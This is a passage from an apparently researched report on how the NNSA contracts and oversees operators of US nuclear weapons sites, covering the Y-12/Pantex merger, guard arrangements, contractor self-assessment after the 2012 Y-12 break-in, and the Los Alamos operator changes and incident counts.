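NNSA formed a team to study its contracts in 2008, and in March 2010 it proposed merging those for Y-12 and Pantex. Both sites did production work, and both contracts were due to expire in 2012. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2011), NNSA expected most of the savings to come from combining support services such as finance, training and human resources, which might eliminate about 1,000 jobs over ten years. GAO considered the savings uncertain and noted that NNSA's own analysis suggested better management could achieve some efficiencies under the existing contracts.

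NNSA asked for bids in December 2011 and set a deadline of 13 March 2012, more than four months before the break-in. According to GAO's *Nuclear Production Partners LLC; Integrated Nuclear Production Solutions LLC* (2013), NNSA would judge bidders' plans for running the plants on four factors: management approach and cost savings, key personnel, past performance, and corporate experience. Security was not one of them, though bidders had to explain how they would cut costs while keeping security effective.

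In January 2013 NNSA chose Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), a company led by Bechtel, over two other teams for a contract it valued at $22.8 billion if CNS stayed the full ten years. One of the losing teams, Nuclear Production Partners, included Babcock & Wilcox, the parent of B&W Y-12. It is hard to tell how much the break-in hurt that team's chances. NNSA's evaluation board rated both that team's and CNS's past performance satisfactory.

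Both losing teams protested to GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. GAO upheld their complaint about the savings. A committee of NNSA's financial specialists had classified each proposed saving as reasonable, partially reasonable, not reasonable or impossible to determine. The largest share of CNS's savings was "partially reasonable", and the committee's chair testified that the committee could not say whether more or less than half of that money was realistic. The official who chose the winner had treated all the promised savings as feasible, including those the committee had rejected. He testified that he had not known about the committee's classifications.

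NNSA reviewed the award and chose CNS again. Nuclear Production Partners protested twice more and lost for the last time in February 2014, according to GAO's *Nuclear Production Partners LLC* (2014). CNS took over both plants on 1 July 2014. B&W Y-12 thus stayed in charge for 23 months after the break-in, so the competition replaced the operator very slowly, even though it had started before the break-in.

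### What the merger saved

The promised savings changed considerably over time. The first figure below comes from GAO's 2011 review, and the others from GAO's *Analyzing Cost Savings Program Could Result in Wider Use* (2020):

| Stage | Savings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the competition | $895 million over ten years | NNSA's estimate |
| CNS's bid | $3.27 billion over ten years | CNS's proposal, including a possible takeover of tritium work at Savannah River |
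| 2017 | $2.9 billion over ten years | CNS's proposal without the tritium work and with other adjustments |
| Results to September 2018 | $515 million, against about $640 million proposed | Savings that NNSA had verified |

These totals are cumulative. If CNS eliminated a job in one year, it could count the saving again in each later year that the cut lasted. GAO considered $515 million a reasonable estimate but thought CNS might struggle to reach $2.9 billion. According to Defense Daily, Bechtel later said NNSA had confirmed about $740 million in savings, a figure GAO did not confirm.

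Most of the savings came from labour, including job cuts. The government and CNS each received a share, and another share went back into the plants. At Y-12, some of the reinvested money paid to replace analogue security cameras with digital ones, so the savings programme directly improved security in at least one way.

Under the original contract, NNSA would grant more years only if CNS delivered at least 80 percent of its proposed savings and scored at least 80 percent on performance. In September 2017 NNSA dropped the fixed savings target because it was not sure CNS would meet it. Officials also told GAO that they considered savings less important than performing the mission. CNS turned out to have achieved 87.1 percent of its proposed savings and received two more years.

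NNSA was less thorough in reporting what the merger had cost. In 2015, GAO's *Reports on the Benefits and Costs of Competing Management and Operating Contracts* called for clearer and more complete reporting to Congress. According to HSToday, NNSA had not adequately explained the assumptions behind its savings estimates. NNSA said it had spent $3.3 million on the competition, but Exchange Monitor reported that GAO criticised it for leaving out some costs.

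### Two contracts again

CNS earned about 70 percent of its at-risk fee for fiscal 2019 but needed 80 percent to qualify for another two years. Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA declined to use the remaining three years of options, so the contract was due to end in September 2021. In November 2021 NNSA chose a new operator for both plants, Nuclear Production One, owned by Fluor and by a subsidiary of the engineering company Amentum, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *NNSA Awards Management and Operations Contract for Y-12, Pantex*.

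Nuclear Production One never took over. In May 2022 NNSA terminated the award and cancelled the competition, saying this would protect the integrity of the contracting process, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. It also said that the combined contract was "no longer suitable" for the plants' growing workload and that it would hold a separate competition for each plant, according to the Department of Energy. NNSA declined to release the documents behind the cancellation, Exchange Monitor reported. NNSA also decided to split the federal office overseeing the plants, which it had created in 2012 by merging two offices.

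In June 2024 NNSA awarded the Pantex contract to PanTeXas Deterrence, whose partners are BWXT, Fluor, SOC and the Texas A&M University System, according to Pantex Plant's *NNSA awards Pantex Management and Operating contract* (2024). The company took over that November. Its contract runs to October 2029 and could last until 2044, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

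CNS still runs Y-12. Leone (2024) reported in *NNSA to extend most expiring contracts, starting with Y-12* that NNSA had decided to keep it there until September 2027. By then CNS will have run the plant for more than 13 years, although in 2020 it failed to earn the last three years of a ten-year contract. NNSA planned to award the next Y-12 contract in 2027, on a schedule that spaces competitions about two years apart. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* explains that holding several competitions at once strains federal staff and makes it harder for bidders to find good managers.

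### One operator or an independent guard force

The government has used several arrangements for guards. At the time of the break-in, the operator of Pantex employed its own guards, and the operator of Los Alamos subcontracted the work to a guard company. The government hired guard companies directly at Y-12, Savannah River and the Nevada test site. The Inspector General had found that the department's guard forces differed in how they were managed, staffed, trained and paid.

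The main argument for a single operator is that the same managers have to weigh the cost of repairing a camera against the cost of posting an officer in its place. At Y-12 the operator was responsible for the repair, while the officers who covered for broken equipment worked under another company's contract. A single operator also cannot blame a guard company for ignoring its alarms, or be blamed by one for failing to maintain them. An operator that subcontracts its guard force can still replace the subcontractor, as B&W Y-12 did with WSI.

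An independent guard company, by contrast, can complain to the government without going through the managers it is complaining about. This matters most when the operator is under pressure to cut costs. CNS received part of the money it saved, mostly by reducing labour, and guards are a labour cost. NNSA tried to limit the danger by refusing to credit savings that harmed the mission, but the harm from having fewer guards may not be visible until someone breaks in. A separate contract also lets the government replace the guards without involving the operator.

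Pantex and Y-12 offer the closest comparison. Babcock & Wilcox led the operators of both plants in 2012, but Pantex had stricter rules on broken cameras and temporary substitutes for them. This is consistent with an operator taking more care of guards' equipment when it employs the guards itself. But NNSA could have imposed the same rules at Y-12 whoever employed the guards, and comparing two plants cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the guard contract.

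Official ratings do not settle the question either. NNSA has praised the guards at Los Alamos, who worked under the operator's control, but it also rated security at Y-12 "excellent" for the year before the break-in, when the guards worked under a separate contract.

The case for one operator is somewhat stronger, because the independent guard company at Y-12 raised its concerns and still could not get the equipment changed. But the 2015 audit suggests that guards under an operator also need a way to take such complaints to federal officials who can order a repair. The current operators of Y-12 and Pantex both include a security company, SOC, among their partners. That may give security specialists more influence over management than WSI had, but SOC's profit depends on the same contracts as its partners' profits.

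## Contractor self-assessment and federal inspection

Federal officials at Y-12 knew that security equipment was broken but did not order repairs. They told investigators that they could no longer intervene because NNSA now relied on the operator to find and fix its own problems. NNSA had adopted this approach partly to save money and partly because many people inside and outside the government thought federal staff interfered too much in routine work. The break-in discredited how NNSA had applied this approach, but the complaints about interference remained.

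### How a contractor assurance system works

A contractor assurance system is the set of procedures and databases with which an operator checks its own work. Under a policy that NNSA issued in February 2011, each operator's system had to have five parts, which GAO described in a 2015 review:

- regular assessments of every facility and organisation at the site, including subcontractors
- a way to learn from accidents and other incidents
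- a process for tracking each defect until someone corrects it
- performance measures that show trends
- a process for using all this information to improve the work

Some operators give federal staff a regularly updated presentation, and others give them access to a live database. At Livermore, the operator sent NNSA weekly figures on 17 measures of security, including the percentage of guards who had qualified with their weapons and the number of self-inspections completed, according to a 2014 GAO review.

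NNSA's field office can then oversee the operator in two ways. In transactional oversight, federal staff inspect the work themselves, for example by visiting a workshop to see whether it is safe. In systems-based oversight, they read the operator's accident reports and check that the system producing those reports is sound. Under the 2011 policy, field offices were to choose a mix of the two based on the risk of the activity, the maturity of the operator's system and the operator's past performance.

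The policy made an exception for nuclear safety and security. Because the risks were so high, NNSA intended federal staff to keep inspecting this work directly, however good the operator's self-assessment system was. On paper, this included the equipment that protected Y-12's uranium.

### The Kansas City trial

The department had been trying since 2002 to rely more on operators' own management systems, and rising security costs strengthened the case for doing so. NNSA's budget for physical security doubled from about $360 million in fiscal 2001 to $728 million in fiscal 2008, largely because the department demanded stronger defences after the attacks of September 2001.

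In 2006 the NNSA Administrator, who thought the reforms were moving too slowly, chose the Kansas City Plant for a trial. GAO examined the trial in another 2014 review. The plant makes more than 85 percent of the components in a nuclear weapon, all of them nonnuclear. It replaced many departmental requirements with industry standards and, by the operator's count, cut its operating requirements from 160 to 71. It closed its fire department and relied on the city's. A board of federal and contractor staff screened new directives and rejected 235 of 370.

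For lower-risk work, federal staff stopped checking compliance item by item and instead monitored the operator's system. They also tied the award fee more to results, such as delivering products on time, and less to how the operator achieved them. The field office gained the power to reject outside auditors' findings but had not used it by the time of GAO's review.

A consultant estimated that the changes had saved nearly $14 million in fiscal 2007, about 3 percent of the plant's budget. Only $936,000 of this came from the federal field office, which did not replace eight employees who left. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the cost of departmental requirements rather than the cost of federal inspectors. NNSA called it an independent audit, but the consultant worked under a purchase order from the plant. A field office official told GAO that nobody had analysed the savings since.

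Kansas City was also an easy place to try this. Its work resembled ordinary aerospace manufacturing, and it had no nuclear facilities. Honeywell, the operator's sole parent company, had well-developed management systems. Federal and contractor staff had built trust over many years. Most other weapons sites had operators with several parent companies and handled far more dangerous material.

In March 2008, the department's independent inspectors thought the new approach could provide enough oversight at Kansas City for less money. But they found that staff shortages had kept the field office from completing a significant share of its planned security reviews. They advised careful analysis before NNSA tried the approach at sites with more complex hazards, or where the operator was not yet good at finding its own mistakes.

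### "Hands-off, eyes-on"

Starting in 2009, NNSA extended parts of the trial to other sites. In 2010 it replaced the department's directives on classified information and physical protection with two policies of its own, which gave operators more authority to make security decisions and accept some risks. The policy on assurance systems followed in 2011. People came to call the new approach "hands-off, eyes-on" oversight.

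Field offices began doing fewer security inspections and relying more on the operators' own inspections, which federal staff sometimes watched. Some field office officials told GAO that they had essentially stopped doing the annual security surveys that departmental policy required.

The department's independent inspectors, who were best placed to contradict operators' reports, began looking less closely just as NNSA began to trust those reports more. From 2010 to 2012 they replaced their comprehensive inspections with narrower reviews. They also issued far fewer formal findings and instead made suggestions, which did not oblige an operator to write a plan for correcting the problem. They resumed comprehensive inspections in April 2012, covering fewer subjects than before, but did not carry one out at Y-12 until after the break-in.

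### The failure at Y-12

Before the break-in, NNSA formally reviewed the operator's assurance system at Y-12 and the field office's oversight of the operator. It rated four of the five elements of the assurance system, and every element of the oversight, "fully meets". NNSA later concluded that such reviews had focused too much on whether a system existed and too little on whether it worked.

Accounts differ on how much the system recorded. According to GAO, the Inspector General found that the operator had properly entered the growing backlog of repairs but had not dealt with it. The operator's review in August 2012 found that the system had not tracked some important measures of equipment maintenance and false alarms. Both findings could be true if the system listed the broken cameras but did not show managers how long they stayed broken.

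Federal officials knew about the backlog, but told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that they could not press for repairs as long as the operator had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. One said they had been instructed not to report on "how" contractors did their work, only to make sure the mission was accomplished.

Headquarters received a better picture than the facts justified. The field office sent quarterly reports to NNSA's security chief, which senior officials said were based on the operator's self-assessments. NNSA then used these reports to give the operator high ratings. The favourable judgements from the operator, the field office and headquarters therefore all rested on the operator's assessment of itself.

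The officials at Y-12 seem to have given up more authority than the 2011 policy required, since it called for direct oversight of security. But NNSA had done little to prevent such a misunderstanding. At Sandia, the federal official in charge of overseeing security told GAO that her office had not received adequate guidance or training on the changes. In March 2012 the department's inspectors warned in a draft study that NNSA's new policies gave contractors too much authority over security and did not clearly separate the contractors' authority from the government's. NNSA's security chief replied in April that the policies were clear. After the break-in, inspectors wrote that the operator's authority at Y-12 appeared "unconstrained".

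A team led by NNSA's own security office also listed ineffective federal oversight among the causes of the break-in. Department officials concluded in another review that the oversight approach "unduly emphasized the contractor assurance process rather than actual performance", so NNSA might not learn of serious problems until they did harm.

Some evidence supports the defence that Y-12 had simply applied the policy badly. A review led by the department's inspectors found that the risks behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12 and that other sites with the most dangerous nuclear material had adequate protection. But some of those sites had been cautious about the reforms. Several field offices kept doing their own inspections, and Los Alamos declined five of 24 recommendations from a cost review, partly because it thought they would increase risk. Officials' caution may partly explain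 those sites' better results.

#### After the break-in

In August 2012 the NNSA Administrator appointed a task force on security. It recommended that NNSA restore the department's directives and, as a priority, draw up a clear plan for the whole security programme. NNSA began restoring the directives but did not write the plan. In 2013 its security office started inspecting sites regularly, but a new acting administrator stopped the inspections. NNSA also reorganised the office twice. Some NNSA officials called the period "chaotic" or "dysfunctional".

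NNSA also abandoned its formal reviews of assurance systems. It started a project to evaluate whether the systems and the field offices' oversight were effective, but never finished it. After Y-12, NNSA had good reason to distrust the old reviews, but dropping them left headquarters with no regular way to check whether a field office relied too heavily on its contractor.

### What GAO found at Los Alamos and across the sites

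At Los Alamos, LANS had to create such a system under its 2005 contract. Laboratory officials expected it to preserve the security improvements made after the archivist removed secret documents. In 2008 a senior federal official at the site told GAO that the system might take another three to four years to complete.

The system could show whether the laboratory had met a major milestone, but it did not yet measure everyday processes. Those measurements would be the most useful part for preventing trouble, because they might reveal a problem before a milestone slipped. The laboratory's own assessment in 2007 found gaps in the system's use across its divisions, and an official said many managers did not yet see why it was useful.

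Federal staff could not easily make up for these gaps. In October 2007 the site office had 13 security employees, which officials said was enough to cover only 15 percent of the laboratory's facilities. The number of security employees had fallen by the time GAO reported.

GAO surveyed all seven field offices for its 2015 review and found that NNSA still had not told them how to judge whether an operator's system was reliable. The 2011 policy contained placeholders for unwritten chapters. Five offices had complete procedures for rating the systems, but they used different methods and scales. One office let the operator assess the maturity of its own system. Three of the seven offices said they relied significantly on systems-based oversight for security, though the survey did not separate the protection of nuclear material from less sensitive security work.

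Officials in five headquarters offices thought operators' self-assessments were not critical enough. A former official who had made the final decisions on fees said he could not tell which evidence came from the operators and which from federal staff, and the people who had written the recommendations could not easily tell him when he asked. Operators could therefore influence their own fees through reports that nobody had traced back to them.

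Field office staff were more confident in the systems because they could compare the data with what they saw on site. That is a good reason for confidence, but it depends on having enough staff to make the comparison. Staffing at the field offices had fallen by about 14 percent in recent years. Most of the offices attributed the reductions to tight budgets, hiring freezes and departures, and only two of the seven said that greater reliance on operators' systems had contributed.

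GAO recommended that NNSA write proper guidance, bring back some form of review and study how many staff it needed. NNSA agreed.

### The case against transactional oversight

In 2012 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found that trust between NNSA and its three laboratories had eroded, and advised the agency to rebuild it, according to GAO. In a 2013 review by the Academies, some researchers said that federal overseers had gone beyond judging the work and were directing it in great detail. The council and the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the government on management, both thought oversight of the laboratories had become excessive and were concerned that burdensome safety and security rules were harming the science.

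In 2014, a panel appointed by Congress and led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, called the relationship between NNSA and its sites "dysfunctional". In its final report that November, the panel recommended that the department eliminate wasteful transactional oversight and pay operators fixed fees instead of award fees.

Distrust also causes practical problems. Baker and Hamilton warned in 2000 that frightened employees would hide their mistakes. Similarly, an operator that expects a penalty for every defect has a reason to stop looking for defects. Staff who spend their time proving that they followed a rule also have less time to ask whether the rule is useful.

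Some rules appeared to waste a lot of time. A 2009 study at Livermore estimated that letting employees leave classified papers out during the day in locked security areas could save up to $48.5 million a year in lost productivity, with no "discernible" increase in risk. GAO reported that the laboratory adopted the change but did not routinely measure its effect, which officials said would be hard to do accurately. Some sites also removed motion sensors they no longer needed, which may have reduced the number of false alarms guards had to answer.

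Direct inspection had not always found important weaknesses either. Before the hard drives disappeared from Los Alamos, inspectors had not criticised the lack of sign-out records in its vaults, because the rules did not require any. Officials at two sites told GAO that the lighter approach after 2009 gave them more opportunity to investigate the causes of security problems instead of checking compliance.

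This evidence shows that transactional oversight can be expensive and can miss serious weaknesses, but not that sites would be as secure with less of it. The largest saving was a forecast, and much of the other evidence is testimony from people subject to the rules. Sandia chose not to let employees leave classified information unattended for long periods, because security infractions had been rising and it did not want to create opportunities for more.

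### Testing whether security works

The two sides agree more than they first appear to, because "oversight" covers several different activities. An inspector can check whether a site follows the rules or test whether its defences work, and the operator can do either of these things itself:

| Question | Evidence from the operator | Evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site follow the rules? | Self-inspections and lists of defects | Surveys and compliance checks |
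| Do the defences work? | Its own drills and equipment tests | Mock attacks and other independent tests |

The critics objected mainly to outsiders checking compliance in detail, while the investigators of the break-in objected to officials accepting the operator's account without testing it. NNSA could largely address both complaints by dropping rules that add little and using the inspectors' time for mock attacks, surprise equipment tests and attempts to copy secret files. GAO was also unhappy in 2008 that LANS earned most of the fee tied specifically to security by meeting compliance milestones.

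The Department of Energy's reforms scaled back comprehensive inspections in 2010. These inspections had usually included a rigorous mock attack, so the cuts removed the test of performance along with the compliance checks. Y-12 had not had a full mock attack since 2009, according to the Project On Government Oversight.

Independent tests have limits too. Inspectors who tested Y-12's alarms in May 2012 correctly found that the system would detect an intruder, but their test did not cover the guards' response or the broken cameras. A test of whether a site can stop an intruder has to include the people and the equipment together, preferably without warning the guards.

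The government also needs staff who understand what they are testing. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors had sent their questions for the Y-12 guards to the contractors in advance. The inspectors said they had to do so partly because of the "eyes on, hands off" approach. A senior security official at the operator said he had handled test material in much the same way at another site. The Inspector General wanted knowledgeable federal officials to check the questions instead.

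There is still disagreement about how much authority federal officials should have over contractors. Officials at Y-12 could learn that the cameras were broken without a mock attack, but they needed the authority to tell the operator to fix them. Critics of transactional oversight wanted less of this kind of direction. Their argument is persuasive for office work and ordinary manufacturing, but much weaker for a camera beside the country's main store of highly enriched uranium, where a few unnecessary repairs would be worth making to avoid a six-month outage.

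### Changes since 2014

Bradley and Jacobson (2014) reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that Frank Klotz, then the head of NNSA, planned to revive wider use of the Kansas City model. A senior official told GAO that NNSA wanted assurance systems to support federal oversight, not replace it. But according to GAO, NNSA concluded that industry standards were not a suitable substitute for the department's directives in nuclear and other high-hazard work. This conclusion was close to what the inspectors had advised in 2008.

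Congress also requires the Secretary of Energy to report by 1 December each year on security at sites with important quantities of nuclear material and to certify that the sites meet the department's requirements, according to GAO. This makes a senior official answerable for the claim, but the certification is reliable only if the inspections supporting it are.

Computer security had similar gaps. Defense One (2022) reported that GAO found NNSA had not fully put in place a strategy for continuously monitoring cybersecurity across the agency. NNSA requires its operators to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven said they were not responsible for this under their contracts. The archivist who took secrets from Los Alamos in 2006 had worked for a subcontractor.

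Federal staffing has not kept pace with the work. In 2014 NNSA had about 1,600 federal employees and its operators had more than 34,000, a ratio of roughly one to 21. By fiscal 2022 the ratio was about one to 33, although GAO may not have counted contractor staff the same way both times. In February 2025 the department dismissed some of NNSA's federal employees and reversed most of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 people, most of its federal workforce.

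NNSA has fewer overseers for each contractor employee, so it has to depend more on what operators report. In fiscal 2025, NNSA found that Triad's assurance system at Los Alamos still did not consistently give it reliable information, 17 years after GAO questioned the system that LANS was building. A pending department proposal would also let the rule on fines for mishandling classified information expire, removing one of the penalties for operators whose failures are discovered.

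## What stays the same when the operator changes

When a weapons site changes operator, a new company signs the contract and brings in a board, a director and a small group of senior managers. Nearly everyone else keeps the same job, building and computers, and the same federal field office oversees the work. NNSA arranged the changes at Los Alamos this way to keep the laboratory's skills, but doing so also kept the working habits that had contributed to the security failures.

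| | 2006: University of California to LANS | 2018: LANS to Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organisation that stayed | University of California | University of California |
| Handover period | 21 December 2005 to 31 May 2006 | Four months, ending 31 October |
| Job offers | All career and fixed-term staff in good standing, except senior managers and people retiring | 10,200 |
| Senior managers | 16 of 20 from outside the laboratory | Director and one of his three deputies from outside; two deputies kept their areas of work |
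| Pensions | Staff chose between two new plans | LANS had to pass its plans on to Triad |

### The new managers

The 2005 contract let LANS drop the university's key managers and anyone who reported directly to the old director. Tseng (2006), in *Los Alamos team continues transition*, reported that LANS had named its 20 leaders in its bid and had recruited 16 of them from outside the laboratory. The list in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* (2006) has 21 names, including a chief security officer and an associate director for safeguards and security. But some of the outsiders had already worked for the university. Michael Anastasio, the new director, came from Livermore, which the university also ran.

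Triad kept more of the old leadership. *Los Alamos National Laboratory Management Transition Begins* (Ambrose, 2018) reports that the existing heads of weapons work and science stayed on as deputy directors, while the new head of operations came from Idaho National Laboratory. This made sense because LANS had lost the contract over its operations, not its science. Thomas Mason, Triad's director, said that changing everything would risk disrupting the mission at an unusually busy time.

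A laboratory can also get a new director without a new operator. Los Alamos changed directors six times between 2003 and 2018, and only two of those changes came with a new contract. The university replaced the director in 2003 and 2005, and LANS did in 2011 and January 2018. Both of the directors LANS appointed in those years had been on its original leadership team.

### Job offers and pensions

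The National Nuclear Security Administration's contract required LANS to offer the existing staff jobs at their current base salaries, with pay and benefits "substantially equivalent" overall to the university's. Staff also kept their length of service, holiday and sick leave. After the transfer, LANS could decide whom to keep and where to assign them. Under the contract, employees who received an offer from the next operator could not collect severance pay, which gave them another reason to accept when Triad took over.

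Pensions caused the most anger in 2006. Staff had to leave the university's pension plan, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Retirement Planning* describes their two options. They could move the pension they had already earned into a similar LANS plan, or leave it with the university and join a savings plan to which LANS also contributed. Anyone who retired from the university before the handover lost the guarantee of a job offer.

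The president of a retirees' group told Tseng that many people were "livid" because the university had promised to keep them in its own plan. A union sued the university and the department and warned of an exodus of specialists, according to CWA's *'Brain Drain' at Los Alamos Lab Endangers National Security*. NNSA received more than 1,300 comments before ruling in March 2006 that the proposed benefits were equivalent enough, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* (2006). Employees then had 60 days to decide.

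According to the University of California, about 6,600 people at Los Alamos moved their pensions to the LANS plan, and about 3,900 did the same at Livermore, where nearly the same partners took over on 1 October 2007. Together they made up nearly three-fifths of the roughly 18,000 former university employees whom Eklund and Oakley counted at the two laboratories.

### Who left

There were good reasons to fear a wave of retirements. Early in 2005, more than a third of the workers at NNSA's eight sites were close to retirement, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear security agency needs more scientists, GAO says* (2005). The Daily Nexus reported that some Los Alamos employees said they were considering retirement because of uncertainty over the contract, and that university leaders and members of Congress visited to ask them to wait for the result.

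The feared exodus of staff from Los Alamos did not happen at the handover. *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006) reports that about 95 percent of employees had responded to their job offers by mid-May 2006, and treats this as evidence that most were staying, although some of the responses may have been refusals.

A larger loss came later, partly because of money. Los Alamos shed about 550 jobs in 2007, about 5 percent of its workforce, through retirements and attrition, according to a news report reposted by the laboratory blog LANL: The Rest of the Story (2008). A report reposted by LANL: The Rest of the Story (2007) attributed further planned cuts to flat budgets, low turnover and about $175 million in added costs under the new operator, including taxes, management fees and retirement benefits. The change of operator therefore put jobs at risk even though the contract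 had protected them at the handover.

Counts of retirements can overstate the loss of expertise. In late 2007, about 600 people at Los Alamos had already retired once and come back. Legislators suggested encouraging them to retire again, but the director refused because he feared lawsuits.

The other changes of operator followed a similar pattern:

- **Livermore, 2007:** Its director, George Miller, warned that a less generous pension plan would lead many more employees to consider leaving, according to LANL: The Rest of the Story (2007). The laboratory was laying off staff by mid-2008.
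- **Y-12 and Pantex, 2014:** About 70 employees declined jobs with CNS, 50 of them at Y-12, and another 130 had already left with financial incentives, according to Jacobson (2014), in *With the Completion of Y-12/Pantex Looming, CNS Going Through Final Readiness Reviews*. Some of these departures were intentional, since CNS had promised to save money by cutting jobs.
- **Sandia, 2017:** A Honeywell subsidiary replaced one owned by Lockheed Martin, so the parent company changed completely, unlike at Los Alamos.

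Mason expected few departures from Los Alamos in 2018. *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* (Leone, 2018) reports that he told the university's regents that some managers employed by LANS's parent companies would return to them. The laboratory had about 12,000 employees and expected to hire around 1,000 a year, or roughly 8 percent of the total, so ordinary recruitment would change the workforce much more.

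### Security during the handover

The goal of the 2006 handover was to keep the laboratory running. According to NNSA's *Integrated Project Execution Plan for Contract Transition* (2006), LANS tracked 913 tasks and the university tracked 707. LANS inspected the buildings and reviewed the laboratory's procedures. It could adopt each procedure, reject it, or accept it for now and change it later. NNSA planned to judge the handover against nine objectives, such as meeting deadlines and limiting disruption. One objective required the security programme to continue without interruption, but none required it to improve.

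The handover also reduced the pressure on the university to perform well. For its last eight months as operator, NNSA paid it a fixed fee of $5.8 million regardless of performance. In fiscal 2004, it could have earned that rate, equivalent to $8.7 million a year, only with top marks. The university still had some reason to do well, because agencies could consult its ratings when it bid for other contracts.

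NNSA's *FY2005 Annual Performance Appraisal of the University Of California's Management and Operation* (2007), which covers those eight months, shows that senior managers put off some reforms. They had planned to issue 15 documents with new rules on quality and safety but issued only eight. NNSA thought the approaching change of operator had made them reluctant.

The same appraisal rated the laboratory "outstanding" for carrying out its yearly security plan. NNSA's site office revised the appraisal in September 2006, a few weeks before police found the archivist's documents. During the period the appraisal covered, the laboratory had left open the computer ports she used to copy files. Like the security targets later tied to LANS's fee, the rating mainly measured whether the laboratory had carried out its plan.

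Besides the moratorium on inspections, NNSA's head had asked headquarters to limit its audits during the handover to "a critical few". The university assigned its subcontracts to LANS and extended those due to expire on 31 May, so the archivist's scanning project could continue under LANS with the same people and equipment.

LANS looked for inherited problems and reported 58 that needed correcting, including weaknesses in cybersecurity, fire protection and criticality safety, according to the Department of Energy's Inspector General. The Inspector General cited the archivist's case as evidence that LANS needed to fix the most serious ones quickly. But the list also had a contractual purpose, since federal staff could join the inspections partly to protect the government from later claims by LANS over problems LANS should have known about. A list made for that purpose could establish who was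 responsible for a weakness without getting it fixed.

Plaue and Gutowski (2018) report in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending October 19, 2018* that Triad, at a readiness review that month, named its main risks as waste handling, project management, staffing and the way staff carried out operations. They say it also wanted to improve discipline and learning from mistakes in the nuclear facilities. Triad thus expected to inherit poor habits along with the staff. Plaue and Gutowski did not list security among the risks, but they were safety inspectors and may have left it out.

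### Expertise and habits

NNSA had little choice about keeping most of the staff. GAO found in 2005 that weapons sites were struggling to get security clearances on time and had fewer well-trained applicants. Some skills were scarce even among people without clearances. Mason said in 2018 that the whole country was short of the engineers who prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions.

Existing employees also know where the secrets are and how the equipment works. LANS relied on the university's staff to explain the laboratory's systems and show LANS managers the facilities. If thousands of those staff had left at once, LANS would have had to rebuild that knowledge while guarding plutonium and millions of classified documents. Dismissing them could also have created a security risk, because they would have taken what they knew with them.

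But people who have worked around a rule for years can go on doing so under a new employer. Late in 2006, APS News asked several people at Los Alamos what had changed. Susan Seestrom, one of LANS's associate directors, said that security was getting more emphasis and there were fewer serious incidents, but that some of the improvements had begun under the university. Brad Holian, a retiree who still worked there part-time, had noticed no major change in the approach to security. Another physicist, who spoke anonymously, had mainly noticed that there were more managers.

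Seestrom and Holian also disagreed about morale. She saw some improvement, especially where technical work was going well, while he described "demoralization and uncertainty". The anonymous physicist said he would not seriously consider joining the laboratory if he were young. Only a handful of people gave interviews and several others declined to comment, so the interviews cannot show how most employees felt. Low morale could harm security if it made people less willing to report mistakes or drove out experienced staff, but the interviews did not establish that either had happened.

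### What a new parent could change in its first year

A new parent could replace the top managers on the first day. In 2006 that meant about 20 people at a laboratory with roughly 10,000 employees, and the new managers depended on the existing staff to tell them what was happening. Shortly before the police search, Anastasio told APS News that the laboratory's safety and security trends were "all very positive". He had only four months of figures, and the archivist's copying did not show up in them.

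Rewriting the rules would have taken longer. Under the contract, the laboratory's existing management systems stayed in force until LANS had dealt with the new requirements, and some changes needed NNSA's approval. LANS would then have had to train thousands of people and check that they followed the new rules.

The parent companies could also send experts to fix problems at government expense. But when NNSA signed the contract, it left the budget for these experts blank, to be agreed during the handover. The parent companies could bring in their own management systems only if NNSA approved and the systems saved money overall, so a better but more expensive system would not have qualified.

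Equipment was the easiest thing to change quickly. In its first weeks, LANS could have ordered staff to lock the computer racks and block the open ports, although checking every classified work area would have taken longer. It did start removing copying functions and centralising classified disks in its first year, but mostly after the police found the archivist's documents.

A new parent could therefore have changed much of the site's equipment and storage within a year, but probably not how most employees behaved when nobody was checking. Four years after Triad took over, NNSA still thought improvements in the laboratory's culture were lagging.

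The quickest improvements did not require a new parent. NNSA's plan for the 2006 handover included a list of critical tasks to address or complete by 31 May. Its criteria covered safety, legal duties, continuity and liability, but did not mention security by name. NNSA could have added the open ports to the list and made both operators responsible for closing them before the handover.

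## Whether changing operators improved security

No public evidence shows that replacing an operator, by itself, made a US nuclear site more secure. Reported incidents at Los Alamos fell sharply around the time LANS took over, but most of the drop came too early for LANS to have caused it. Laboratory officials nevertheless cited the drop as progress. In October 2007, an operator with nearly the same owners as LANS took over Livermore, which failed a mock attack within seven months.

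### The incident counts at Los Alamos

The best public figures come from a January 2008 GAO review, which counted incidents at Los Alamos that compromised or may have compromised classified information. It found 57 in the Department of Energy's database between October 2002 and June 2007. Thirty-seven were in the most serious category, confirmed or suspected disclosure of weapons data. Of the rest, nine involved secret information and 11 involved confidential information, which is a lower classification level.

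Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* gives the yearly totals, which are for fiscal years beginning in October:

| Fiscal year | Incidents | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | University of California |
| 2004 | 16 | University of California |
| 2005 | 18 | University of California |
| 2006 | 5 | University of California for eight months, LANS for four |
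| 2007 (nine months only) | 4 | LANS |

Four incidents in nine months works out to between five and six a year, so the rate did not fall further after 2006. GAO declined to call the decline a trend.

Some of these incidents may have been paperwork errors. In November 2003 the laboratory could not account for nine disks and other items during a move to another building. The department concluded that somebody had probably destroyed them before the move, yet GAO listed the case among its examples of the most serious incidents. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean better record-keeping as well as fewer leaks.

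### What caused the fall

Chance is a poor explanation for the drop in incidents. The laboratory reported 48 in the first 36 months and nine in the next 21, when the earlier rate would have produced 28. A return to normal after a bad year doesn't explain the drop either. It might explain a fall from 18 incidents a year to about 15, but not a fall to nine in 21 months, because each of the three earlier years had at least 14.

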